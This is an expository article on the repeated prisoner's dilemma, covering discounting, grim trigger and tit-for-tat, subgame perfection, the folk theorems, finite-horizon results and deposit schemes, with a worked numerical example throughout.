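# Cooperation in repeated dilemma games: folk theorems, finite memory and retaliation as a model of self-enforcing outcomes

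## Repeated dilemmas and what makes an outcome self-enforcing

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom can get a lighter sentence by testifying against the other. Economists and political scientists use the game to study firms that could undercut each other's prices and states that could break a treaty. Such parties often meet again, so a player who defects today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of this situation. The main question is when the prospect of retaliation is enough to keep both players cooperating, with no court or other authority to make them.

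### One round of the dilemma

The running example uses the payoffs below, which come from an experiment in *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) in which people played against a computer. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2 cooperates (C) | Player 2 defects (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates (C) | 75, 75 | 15, 120 |
| Player 1 defects (D) | 120, 15 | 30, 30 |

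The four payoffs have conventional names: the temptation T = 120 for defecting alone, the reward R = 75 for mutual cooperation, the punishment P = 30 for mutual defection and the sucker's payoff S = 15 for cooperating alone. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defection earns 120 instead of 75 against a cooperator and 30 instead of 15 against a defector, so a single round ends in mutual defection (DD) with 30 each. DD is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Talking beforehand does not help, because a player who believes the other's promise to cooperate still earns more by defecting.

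An outcome is efficient if no other feasible outcome gives one player more without giving the other less. DD is inefficient, since both players prefer CC. The lopsided outcomes CD and DC are efficient, although their combined payoff of 135 is below the 150 from mutual cooperation. Many authors include this ranking in the definition of the prisoner's dilemma by requiring 2R > T + S. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026) imposes the condition so that mutual cooperation alone has the highest combined payoff. Without it, two players might do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Here, taking turns gives each player an average of 67.5 a round, compared with 75 from mutual cooperation.

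Two ratios are enough to describe the incentives. Both are measured relative to R − P, the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. The gain from defecting on a cooperator is g = (T − R)/(R − P) = 45/45 = 1, and the loss from cooperating with a defector is ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P) = 15/45 = 1/3. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, used this normalisation to compare experiments with different payoffs. They found that the original scale of the payoffs had no statistically significant effect of its own on cooperation.

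### The repeated game and the discount factor

In a repeated game, or supergame, the same two players play the same stage game each round and see each other's moves after every round. A strategy is a rule that specifies a move for every possible history, or record of past moves, including histories that the strategy itself would never produce. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* explains, a strategy for a two-round dilemma contains five moves, one for the first round and one for each of the four outcomes that could follow it. For ten rounds, the number is 349,525. A usable strategy therefore has to summarize the history in a short form.

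Deterrence depends on the moves a strategy prescribes for histories that should never occur. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*, suggest reading these moves as the other players' beliefs about what would happen if someone broke the plan.

If both players know which round is the last, cooperation unravels, at least in theory. In the last round, neither player has any future cooperation to lose, so both defect. Play in the second-to-last round then cannot affect the last, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. The usual model therefore has no known last round. Osborne and Rubinstein recommend an infinite horizon when, after each round, the players expect another, even if the situation must end some day. They disagree in print about how to model people in a laboratory who know they will play twenty rounds. Rubinstein thinks these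 people mostly ignore the end until it is near, so the infinite model describes their reasoning better. Osborne replies that the infinite model has so many equilibria that agreement with one of them explains very little.

An endless stream of payoffs has no finite sum unless later rounds count for less. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff two rounds away has weight δ², and so on. The discounted average of a stream v₁, v₂, v₃, … is

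(1 − δ)(v₁ + δv₂ + δ²v₃ + …).

The factor 1 − δ puts the result on the same scale as a single round's payoff, so 75 in every round averages 75. A player who receives 120 once and 30 in every later round averages 120(1 − δ) + 30δ, or 120 − 90δ. That is 75 when δ is 0.5 and 39 when δ is 0.9.

The discount factor δ can represent impatience or the probability that the game continues for another round. In the second case, round t takes place with probability δᵗ⁻¹, and the expected total payoff is the same weighted sum as before. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ): two when δ is 0.5, four when it is 0.75 and ten when it is 0.9. Laboratory experiments use this second version, which Dal Bó and Fréchette trace to a 1978 experiment by Roth and Murnighan. When both impatience and uncertainty are present, δ is the product of the discount weight and the continuation probability. A player who gives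 the next round a weight of 0.95 and sees an 80% chance of reaching it has a δ of 0.76.

Some papers drop discounting and rank payoff streams by their long-run average. Payoffs in any finite number of rounds don't affect this average, so a player would accept a temporary loss, however long, for a slightly better payoff in every round afterwards.

### Two ways to retaliate

Two strategies are very common. Under grim trigger, a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Under tit-for-tat, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two grim-trigger players cooperate in every round, as do two tit-for-tat players, so the two pairs behave differently only after a defection. Suppose player 1 deviates by defecting in round 1, and both players follow the strategy from round 2 on. The table shows the defection and the next five rounds.

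| Round | Grim trigger: moves | Payoffs | Tit-for-tat: moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DC | 120, 15 | DC | 120, 15 |
| 2 | DD | 30, 30 | CD | 15, 120 |
| 3 | DD | 30, 30 | DC | 120, 15 |
| 4 | DD | 30, 30 | CD | 15, 120 |
| 5 | DD | 30, 30 | DC | 120, 15 |
| 6 | DD | 30, 30 | CD | 15, 120 |

With grim trigger, one defection ends cooperation permanently. Over the six rounds, player 1 collects 270 points and player 2 collects 165, whereas unbroken cooperation would have given each of them 450. With tit-for-tat, player 2 defects in round 2 because player 1 defected in round 1, while player 1 cooperates because player 2 had cooperated. They keep swapping roles indefinitely, and each collects 405 points over the six rounds.

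### Equilibria and empty threats

In the repeated game, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player could raise their own discounted average by switching to any other strategy. This condition applies only to the play that the strategies actually produce, so it allows threats that nobody would carry out. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a firm decides whether to enter a market, and if it enters, the incumbent either fights or accommodates it. Staying out gives the entrant 0 and the incumbent 2. Entry gives each firm 1 if the incumbent accommodates and −1 if it fights. It is a Nash equilibrium for the incumbent to plan to fight any entry and the entrant to stay out, because entering would lower the entrant's payoff to −1, and the incumbent's plan doesn't reduce its own payoff if entry never happens. But once the entrant is in the market, the incumbent does better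 by accommodating it, so an entrant who foresees this will enter.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in the rest of the game after every history, including histories that would not occur if the players followed those strategies. The incumbent's plan to fight does not meet this requirement, so the only subgame-perfect outcome is entry followed by accommodation. A theory of retaliation needs this standard because the injured player must still want to retaliate when the time comes.

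The one-shot deviation test removes the need to compare every possible strategy after every possible history. It checks whether a player can gain by changing only the current move and returning to the strategy from the next round on. If neither player can gain this way after any history, the strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this for finite games by looking at the last departure in a profitable plan. Either that departure raises the player's payoff on its own, or the player can drop it without losing the gain, and the same reasoning applies to the departure before it. The test also works in an endless game with discounting, because payoffs far enough in the future weigh too little to make an otherwise unprofitable plan profitable.

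When both players use grim trigger, there are only two kinds of history to check. If nobody has defected yet, cooperating yields an average of 75 and defecting yields 120 − 90δ, so cooperation is a best choice when δ is at least 0.5. If someone has defected, the other player will defect forever. Cooperating would then earn 15 in the current round instead of 30 and change nothing afterwards, so defecting is best at any δ. Grim trigger therefore passes when δ is at least 0.5. Duffy and colleagues derive the same threshold for a person who plays against a computer using grim trigger, assuming that the person cares only about expected points. A strong dislike of risk would raise the threshold, but they calculate that it would have to be implausibly strong to make defection the better choice at δ = 0.67.

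The wording of a strategy can decide whether it passes. Suppose each player reacted only to the other's defections. A player who had just defected would then have to cooperate for one round with an opponent who was already punishing, and would earn 15 instead of the 30 from defecting. *Repeated games* (2005), a set of Helsinki lecture notes, points out this flaw and corrects it by having both players defect after either one does.

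Retaliation has a limit, because a player can always secure a certain amount alone. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, defines the minmax payoff as the lowest payoff to which opponents can hold a player who anticipates their actions. If player 2 cooperates, player 1's best reply earns 120, and if player 2 defects, it earns 30. The minmax payoff is therefore 30, and no equilibrium can give a player a lower average, since always defecting guarantees that much. By the folk theorems, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of payoffs above this minimum. In the dilemma, the harshest punishment is defection, which is also the equilibrium action in a single round, so a grim player has no reason not to carry it out, although in other games punishing can hurt the punisher.

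### Finite memory and finite automata

A strategy has finite memory, or bounded recall, if its move depends only on what happened in the last M rounds. For tit-for-tat, M = 1. Another way to limit strategies is to allow only those that a finite automaton can carry out. A finite automaton has a finite number of states, including a starting state, with a move for each state and a rule that determines the next state after each round. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, drew such machines for several familiar strategies. Unconditional cooperation takes one state, and tit-for-tat and grim trigger take two each. A strategy that answers a defection with three rounds of punishment and then returns to cooperation takes four.

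Grim trigger shows that a strategy with finitely many states can still require unlimited memory. It has only two states, but its punishment state records a defection no matter how long ago it happened. If both players happen to cooperate for M rounds long after a defection, a player who remembers only those rounds cannot tell that anyone ever defected, while a grim player goes back to defecting. The converse does hold, because the last M rounds can have only 4ᴹ different records. A finite automaton can therefore run any strategy with finite memory, though it may need a great many states (there are 1,024 such records when M is 5).

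### Agreements with and without an enforcer

Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, gave the term its standard definition. In a self-enforcing agreement, each party decides alone whether to continue, and stops if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the present value of the expected gain from continuing. No outsider enforces the terms, identifies violations, assesses damages or imposes penalties. Telser (1987), in a chapter of the same title, adds that the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement, and that nobody rules on whether a violation was wilful or accidental.

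In the running game, a player who stops cooperating gains an extra 45 points from one defection. A player who continues gets 75 points a round instead of 30 from the next round on, and the present value of that 45-point difference is 45δ/(1 − δ). The two are equal at δ = 0.5, the same threshold as for grim trigger, because ending the agreement in a dilemma means falling back on mutual defection.

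If a court enforced the agreement by fining every defector more than 45 points, cooperation would be the best choice even in a single round and even for a player with no interest in the future. But the court would have to establish what happened and be able to collect the fine. The parties to a self-enforcing agreement need only observe each other, though the loss they can threaten is never larger than the value of the relationship. If the chance of another round drops to 0.3, continuing is worth about 19 points, and each player gains by defecting even though the terms of the agreement have not changed.

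Later work often uses "self-enforcing" more broadly than Telser did. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) asked which wages and levels of performance a firm and an employee can sustain without a formal contract, and modelled self-enforcing contracts as perfect equilibria of a repeated game. They took the idea of treating equilibria as self-enforcing agreements from Robert Aumann's 1974 work. In this sense, an outcome can be self-enforcing even if the players punish a violation for a few rounds and then return to cooperation. Mutual defection in every round is also self-enforcing, at any discount factor, because neither player can gain by being the only one to cooperate.

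## Working out which outcomes can be sustained

Permanent cooperation and permanent defection are only two of the self-enforcing outcomes in the running game. To find the others, list the payoff pairs from a single round, add every average of those pairs, and discard any pair that gives a player less than the minmax payoff. By the folk theorems, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost everything that is left. (The name refers to the basic result, which game theorists knew and used before anyone published it.)

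### The feasible set

The four possible outcomes of a round give players 1 and 2 payoffs of (75, 75), (15, 120), (120, 15) and (30, 30). The feasible set of the repeated game is the convex hull of these four points, which contains all their weighted averages. On a graph, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Players who spend half their rounds at one outcome and half at another get roughly the average of the two payoff pairs, and other proportions give other weighted averages.

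The minmax payoff of 30 cuts off the corners (15, 120) and (120, 15), where one player exploits the other in every round. The remaining area has corners at (30, 30), (75, 75), (30, 108.75) and (108.75, 30).

The figure of 108.75 comes from the edge between CC and CD. If the players choose CD in a share s of the rounds and CC in the rest, player 1 averages 75 − 60s and player 2 averages 75 + 45s. When s is 3/4, player 1 averages 30 and player 2 averages 108.75. No efficient pair that gives both players at least 30 is more unequal.

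The theorems usually require each player to get strictly more than minmax, so (30, 108.75) doesn't qualify, but pairs very close to it do. A simple example is (35, 105), which the players average by repeating a cycle of one round of CC and two of CD. If either departs from the cycle, both defect forever. Player 2 exploits player 1 in two rounds out of three, but player 1 still does better than the 30 a round from mutual defection. Because that advantage is small, the cycle needs a δ of about 0.93, compared with 0.5 for permanent cooperation. Wasteful outcomes also qualify. Players who cooperate in two rounds out of nine and defect in the other seven average 40 each, and the same threat can keep them to that plan.

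### Reaching an average

The two standard ways to turn an average such as (35, 105) into a plan of play are rotation, as in the three-round cycle, and public randomisation, where both players see the result of a random draw before they move. For example, they could roll a die each round and play CC on a one or a two and CD on anything else. The expected payoffs before each roll are then exactly 35 and 105. Because both players see the die, each knows at once if the other makes the wrong move. If only player 1 could see it, player 2 could not tell an unlucky roll from a deviation.

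With rotation, the order matters because earlier rounds weigh more. At a δ of 0.9, player 1's discounted average from the three-round cycle is 37.1 if it starts with CC and 32.9 if it starts with the two rounds of CD. Fudenberg and Maskin (1991), in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, describe a method for hitting the target exactly, which they credit to Sorin. Each outcome has a target share of the total discounted weight, and in every round the players choose the outcome that is furthest short of its share. With targets of 1/3 for CC and 2/3 for CD and a δ of 0.9, they play CD for the first four rounds and CC in the fifth. The method works when δ is above 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of possible outcomes in a round, so a game with four outcomes needs a δ above 0.75.

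A sequence of outcomes can average exactly to the target over the whole game and still not be an equilibrium, because a player's payoffs from some round onward might average less than minmax, and the player would then abandon the plan. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by building the sequence from short cycles instead of single outcomes. Each cycle averages close to the target, so the average payoffs from any round onward also stay close to it if δ is close enough to 1.

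Sufficiently patient players can therefore do without a public draw, but at any particular δ a draw can still make a difference. *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games* (2010) gives an example where, without public draws, the set of equilibrium payoffs is not convex at any δ, so an average of two equilibrium payoffs may not be an equilibrium payoff itself. This is compatible with the folk theorem, which starts from a given target payoff and requires only that δ be high enough for that target.

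### The classical theorem and Friedman's version

According to the classical folk theorem, any feasible payoffs above minmax are the average payoffs of some Nash equilibrium if the players discount the future little enough. In the proof, the players follow a plan that produces the target payoffs. If one of them departs from it, the others minmax that player forever. A player who departs can gain for only one round and then loses in every later round, so a patient player stays with the plan.

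The theorem's weakness is that it allows empty threats, which subgame perfection rules out. Minmaxing someone forever may hurt the punishers more than the offender, and in that case they would not go through with it. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't have this problem, because the punishment is also the one-shot equilibrium. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1990) derives this from a more general result. If each player has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives that player exactly the minmax payoff, switching to it can replace any other punishment. Every payoff pair from a Nash equilibrium is then also available in a subgame-perfect one.

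*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) avoids empty threats in other games by using a milder punishment: after a deviation, the players switch permanently to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. Nobody can gain by departing from that equilibrium, so the threat is credible. The method can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than the one-shot equilibrium does. In the running game, these are the same payoffs that the classical theorem covers, because each player's one-shot equilibrium payoff and minmax payoff are both 30.

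In other games, Friedman's theorem covers less. Suppose two firms choose quantities, have no costs, and sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. In the one-shot equilibrium, each produces 4 and earns 16. In the Stackelberg outcome, one firm commits to a quantity before the other chooses. It produces 6 and earns 18, while the other produces 3 and earns 9. The second firm's minmax payoff is 0, since its rival can produce 12 units and drive the price to 0, so a profit of 9 satisfies the classical theorem. But a return to the one-shot equilibrium would raise that firm's profit from 9 to 16, so the threat of it would not deter the firm from deviating. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, mention the Stackelberg outcome as one that Friedman's theorem does not cover.

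### Punishing those who fail to punish

Aumann and Shapley in 1976, and Rubinstein in 1977, showed that players who do not discount can still sustain the whole set of payoffs above minmax. In their construction, the others minmax an offender only long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, and then everyone returns to the original plan. Any punisher who shirks becomes the next target, anyone who fails to punish the shirker becomes the target after that, and so on. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) points out that under long-run average payoffs, the conditions for a subgame-perfect equilibrium are no stricter than those for a Nash equilibrium.

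With discounting, this chain of threats can break down, as Fudenberg and Maskin show with a game in which two players each choose A or B. Both get 1 if they both choose A, and −1 if they both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets −2. The minmax payoff is 0, because a player whose opponent chooses B does best by choosing A.

Suppose the players aim for an average of 0.1 each by mixing rounds of AA with rounds of BB. In a BB round, either player can gain 1 by switching to A. The other then has to choose B for long enough to cancel that gain. During the punishment, the offender gets 0 instead of 0.1 and loses 0.1 a round, while the punisher gets −2 instead of 0.1 and loses 2.1 a round, 21 times as much. The punisher therefore loses 21 points to take 1 point from the offender. A punisher will accept that loss only if threatened with a loss of 21 points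 for refusing. Carrying out that second threat means losing 441 points, so the third threat must be a loss of 441. Without discounting, longer punishments can impose losses of any size. With a δ of 0.999, even permanent punishment takes only about 100 points from a player in present value, so the chain fails at the 441-point threat. With a higher δ, the chain still fails, but at a later threat.

For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin replaced the chain with a single punishment that both players take part in. After any deviation, each minmaxes the other for a fixed number of rounds, n, and then they return to the plan. If either departs during the punishment, the n rounds start again. Let v be a player's target payoff, p the payoff when both are minmaxing and b the highest payoff available in any round. At the start of the punishment, the player's discounted average is

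w = (1 − δⁿ)p + δⁿv.

The construction works if v is greater than (1 − δ)b + δw, which makes the punishment long enough to deter deviation, and w is above the minmax payoff, which keeps the punishment short enough that players would rather finish it than restart it.

In the A and B game, one round of punishment is enough at a δ of 0.99. Both players choose B and get −1, then go back to averaging 0.1, so w is 0.089. A player who refuses and chooses A gets 0 in that round but faces the same punishment in the next one, so refusing only delays the 0.089. Reluctant punishers need no further threat, because the punishment restarts whichever player refuses.

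### Three or more players

This method doesn't carry over directly to larger groups. With three players, there may be no combination of actions in which every pair minmaxes the third. The theorem itself can also fail. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players each choose one of two options. Each gets 1 if all three choose the same option and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, so each player's minmax payoff is 0. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4 at any δ below 1.

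To see why, suppose each of the three players chooses between the two options, possibly at random. At least two of them must each pick the same option with a probability of at least 1/2. The remaining player can choose that option too and match them with a probability of at least 1/4. Let a be the lowest payoff in any equilibrium. In every round of an equilibrium, some player could deviate and get at least 1/4 in that round and at least a from then on. No equilibrium payoff can therefore be lower than (1 − δ)/4 + δa. Since this applies to a as well, a must be at least 1/4.

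The three players always receive the same payoff, so the feasible set is a line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The players cannot hurt an offender without hurting themselves equally, or reward a punisher without also rewarding the offender.

Fudenberg and Maskin excluded such cases with a condition called full dimensionality, which requires the feasible set to have as many dimensions as there are players. It is then possible to change one player's payoff while leaving the others' alone. Their strategies have three phases:

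- The players follow the plan that produces the target payoffs.
- If player j deviates, the others minmax j for a fixed number of rounds.
- They then move permanently to a plan that gives j less than the original target and gives everyone else a small bonus compared with what they would get if they had been the offender.

If anyone deviates during the punishment or afterwards, a new punishment of that player begins. The offender cannot gain by resisting, since this only postpones the better payoffs that come later. A punisher who shirks avoids a few rounds of losses but gives up the bonus in every round after the punishment ends, which is worth more if δ is close enough to 1. The punishment must last longer when the offender could have gained more. With payoffs measured from minmax, a player who could gain 90 in one round and would get 20 a round after the punishment must be punished for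 at least four rounds, because 90 is more than four times 20 but less than five times 20. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) uses the same sequence of deviation, minmax and reward in a more recent folk theorem.

Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, showed that the proof needs only a weaker condition than full dimensionality, which is that no two players have equivalent utilities. Two players have equivalent utilities if one player's payoff always equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the other's. Three people dividing a fixed sum don't satisfy full dimensionality, because any two shares determine the third, but no two of them have equivalent utilities. Abreu and colleagues also proved that their condition is necessary in games where no two players can be at or below their lowest attainable payoffs simultaneously.

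Punishment is also harder to enforce when the best way to minmax a player is to choose at random. If one player wins by matching the other's choice of heads or tails, a predictable choice lets the first player win every time, while a fair coin toss limits the wins to half on average. The other players see the punisher's choice but not whether a coin decided it, so the punisher might simply pick the more pleasant action. Fudenberg and Maskin remove this temptation by reducing the punisher's later bonus by exactly the amount gained from that action, which leaves no reason to favour one action over another. The problem doesn't arise in the running dilemma, because punishing by defection involves no chance.

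### A known last round

All of these results require that the game have no known last round. If the players in the running example know that they will play exactly ten rounds, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is defection in every round, which gives them 300 points each instead of 750. This follows from backward induction, which works out the last decision first and then moves to earlier ones, and the result would be the same for a thousand rounds.

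Cooperation fails because the last round can end in only one way. Suppose each player could also withdraw, and that both got 0 if either did. The one-shot game would then have two equilibria, mutual defection with 30 each and mutual withdrawal with 0 each. (If one player withdraws, the other gets 0 whether or not they withdraw too.) Now the players can agree to cooperate until the last two rounds and then defect in both. If anyone breaks the agreement earlier, both withdraw for the rest of the game. A player who defects in the last cooperative round gains 45 points but loses 30 in each of the two remaining rounds. In a game of 100 rounds without discounting, each player collects 7,410 points, or 74.1 a round. The option to withdraw helps even though nobody uses it, because it gives the players something to lose at the end.

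Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, turned this idea into a folk theorem for long finite games. They assumed full dimensionality and that each player's payoff differs between at least two one-shot equilibria. The end phase doesn't get longer with the game, so its effect on average payoffs becomes negligible in long games.

Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found that the folk theorem can hold in a finitely repeated game even if only one player has two equilibrium payoffs in the one-shot game. In a three-player example, that is player 3. The others can threaten player 3 with the worse payoff to get player 3 to make an otherwise unattractive move shortly before the end. That move changes what player 2 can earn, so player 2 can be threatened too, and threats that use both players' moves can then influence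 player 1. Without discounting, player 2 has more than one possible equilibrium payoff only if there are at least 5 rounds, and player 1 only if there are at least 19. If no such chain reaches every player, those left out get their one-shot equilibrium payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game is. The chain can't start in the prisoner's dilemma because neither player has a second equilibrium payoff in the one-shot game.

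Infinite repetition does not guarantee cooperation either. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, consider an infinitely repeated dilemma in which the discount factor δ starts near 1 and gradually falls towards 1/2 without reaching it. Mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 0 and cooperating alone −3. If defecting alone pays 4, players who start out patient enough can sustain any feasible payoffs above minmax. If it pays 5, they can sustain only mutual defection. Grim trigger requires a δ of at least 0.5 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so with the payoff of 5 cooperation must eventually fail, and it unravels backwards from there. Benoît and Krishna conclude that whether the later part of the game offers a severe enough threat matters more than the number of rounds.

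Theorists have found other ways to sustain cooperation in finitely repeated games. Some limit what players can do by restricting the automata they can use, and others change what players know by introducing slight doubt about the opponent's type.

### Refundable deposits

*Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes using money to create the missing threat. After every round, each player may deposit a sum with a neutral intermediary. The intermediary pays no interest and returns the money after the last round, except to the first player who broke the plan by making the wrong move or withholding a deposit. After any breach, the players also go back to the one-shot equilibrium.

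In the last round of the running game, defecting gains 45 points, so each player must have at least 45 at stake by then. This minimum is the same for every discount factor and number of rounds. Two rounds are not enough, because a player would have to deposit all 45 after the first round, and defecting immediately would be better at any δ below 1. Three rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.75. The table shows the schedule that reduces players' payoffs least for δ = 0.9, with the discounted value of a player's payoffs from each round to the end.

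| Round | Deposit after the round | Value of keeping to the plan | Value of defecting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 198.3 | 171.3 |
| 2 | 36 | 147 | 147 |
| 3 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

In rounds 2 and 3, a player does equally well by cooperating or defecting. A slightly larger stake would break these ties. The players recover all their deposits, so they lose only from the delay, about 5 points in present value. They deposit most of the money late so that the intermediary holds it for less time.

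Salizzoni and colleagues prove that, for a long enough finite game, deposits can reproduce any plan that Friedman's threat would sustain with some margin in the infinite game. A long series of small deposits has a limited cost in present value, while the total at stake keeps growing. For most of the prisoner's dilemmas they take from earlier studies, two or three rounds are enough. The required number rises as δ falls toward the lowest level that allows cooperation in the infinite game, and below that level no number is enough.

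The players make the deposits voluntarily, but the arrangement is not self-enforcing in Telser's sense. The intermediary does part of a court's job, because it has to observe every move, keep the money safe and follow the refund rule. Salizzoni and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism "relocates the commitment requirement rather than removing it". It is most useful when the parties can find someone to hold money under a fixed rule but no one to force them to cooperate.

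### If almost anything is possible

A common objection to the folk theorems is that they permit too many outcomes. Benoît and Krishna describe the set of equilibrium outcomes as "essentially unrestricted" when the future matters enough. If permanent cooperation, permanent defection and a cycle that gives one player three times the other's payoff are all equilibria, it is hard to think of behaviour that would count as evidence against the theory.

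The usual reply is that the theorems only identify payoffs that can arise in equilibrium. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) emphasises that they leave open whether players will ever reach those payoffs. Benoît and Krishna see the theory's purpose as finding when repetition allows outcomes that a single round does not. Many cases do not qualify. For example, repetition achieves nothing in a dilemma with a known last round, and three players with identical interests cannot threaten each other with the worst outcome.

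The theorems are also most permissive as δ approaches 1, and the set of sustainable outcomes at a given discount factor is usually smaller. In the running game with a δ of 0.8, permanent cooperation is an equilibrium, but the three-round cycle that pays 35 and 105 is not. With a δ of 0.3, no threat can sustain permanent cooperation, since a defector gets at least 93 on average even if the other player retaliates forever. The players can still take turns exploiting each other in equilibrium, because the one who cooperates alone gives up only 15 points and gets 120 in the next round.

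This reply is more convincing for someone designing an agreement than for someone trying to explain one. A designer needs to know whether the parties would have reason to keep to the terms, and the folk theorems address that question. Someone who observes two firms charging a high price for years learns from the theorems only that the price could be an equilibrium. A low price could have been one too, so explaining the high price also requires an account of how the firms came to expect it from each other.

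## Choosing a punishment and checking that it will be carried out

Players who want to cooperate in every round need to know in advance what will follow a defection. A defector must lose more from the punishment than they gained by defecting, and both players must be willing to carry out the punishment once a defection has happened. In the running game, a defector immediately gains T − R = 45 points. Punishments differ in how quickly they take those points back and in how much the cheated player loses by carrying them out.

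Grim trigger deters defection in the running game when δ is at least 0.5. Its threshold in any prisoner's dilemma is (T − R)/(T − P), so a temptation of 100 instead of 120 would lower it to about 0.36. Grim trigger is a useful benchmark because no other punishment can sustain permanent cooperation at a lower δ. A defector can always secure at least 30 in each later round, and grim trigger already limits the defector to 30.

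### Defecting for a fixed number of rounds

A milder rule is for both players to defect for k rounds after any defection and then return to cooperation. The defector still gains 45 points but loses 45 in only k later rounds, so the rule deters defection when

T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ).

| Rounds of mutual defection | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest δ that deters defection | none below 1 | 0.618 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.509 | 0.5 |

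One round of punishment is never enough here, because a loss of 45 points in the next round always counts for less than a gain of 45 now. Adding a second round makes a large difference, and later rounds add little. A pair with a δ of 0.6 needs three rounds, because two rounds give 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96, just short of the required 1.

Both players will carry out this punishment at any δ, because each does best in any round by defecting when the other defects, and cooperating would not end the punishment any sooner.

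The victim still loses points by punishing. At a δ of 0.8, the loss compared with an immediate return to cooperation is 81 points for two rounds of mutual defection and 225 for permanent defection, in present value at the start of the punishment. If the threat works and nobody makes a mistake, the players never suffer these losses, so a harsh punishment is as good as a mild one. The case for a short punishment depends on the chance that someone will defect by accident.

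A designer may also be unsure how patient the players are. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) points out that standard predictions rely on common knowledge of the exact discount factor δ. It instead studies strategies that are optimal at every sufficiently high δ. A punishment of two rounds of mutual defection meets this standard, because the same rule works at any δ of 0.618 or higher.

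Win-stay lose-shift punishes a defection for a single round. A player repeats the last move after a payoff of 75 or 120 and switches after 15 or 30. If player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates, player 1 defects again in the next round and player 2 switches to defection. Both then get 30, so both switch back to cooperation. Breitmoser (2012), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, calls the strategy "perfect tit-for-tat" and notes that it is an equilibrium only if one round of punishment is enough to deter defection. In the running game, one round is not enough at any δ below 1, because a defector gains 45 points and loses only 45 in the next round. If the temptation payoff were 100, a defector would gain 25 points and still lose 45, so one round would be enough at a δ of about 0.56 or higher.

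### Testing tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat can fail either because a player gains by defecting against it or because a player who is supposed to retaliate prefers not to.

Suppose player 2 uses tit-for-tat, and we want to know whether player 1 can gain by breaking off cooperation. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, lecture notes from Northwestern University, lists three plans to check: defecting forever, defecting once and then cooperating, and defecting for several rounds and then cooperating.

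Defecting forever against tit-for-tat is unprofitable when δ is at least 0.5, as with grim trigger. A player who defects once and then cooperates gains 45 points but gets 15 instead of 75 in the next round. That loss of 60 at least cancels the gain only if δ is at least 45/60 = 0.75. Defecting for two rounds before cooperating is unprofitable from a δ of about 0.57, and longer spells don't raise the requirement above 0.75. Tit-for-tat is therefore a Nash equilibrium in the running game when δ is at least 0.75. Players must be more patient than under grim trigger because a defector can restore cooperation by accepting one bad round.

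Subgame perfection also requires tit-for-tat to be the best choice after a defection. The moves tit-for-tat makes next depend only on the last round, so there are four cases. For each one, the table compares player 1's average payoff from following tit-for-tat with the payoff from departing from it once.

| Last round | Move under tit-for-tat | Average from following it | Average from departing once | Following is best when |
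|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | C | 75 | (120 + 15δ)/(1 + δ) | δ ≥ 0.75 |
| CD | D | (120 + 15δ)/(1 + δ) | 75 | δ ≤ 0.75 |
| DC | C | (15 + 120δ)/(1 + δ) | 30 | δ ≥ 1/6 |
| DD | D | 30 | (15 + 120δ)/(1 + δ) | δ ≤ 1/6 |

The fractions are averages over the alternating payoffs of 120 and 15 that follow a single defection.

No δ satisfies all four conditions, because the CC and CD rows together require a δ of exactly 0.75 and the DC and DD rows together require exactly 1/6. A δ high enough to make defection unattractive also makes retaliation unattractive. At a δ of 0.8, for example, a victim who retaliates starts the alternating pattern and averages about 73.3 a round, while a victim who ignores the defection goes back to 75 a round.

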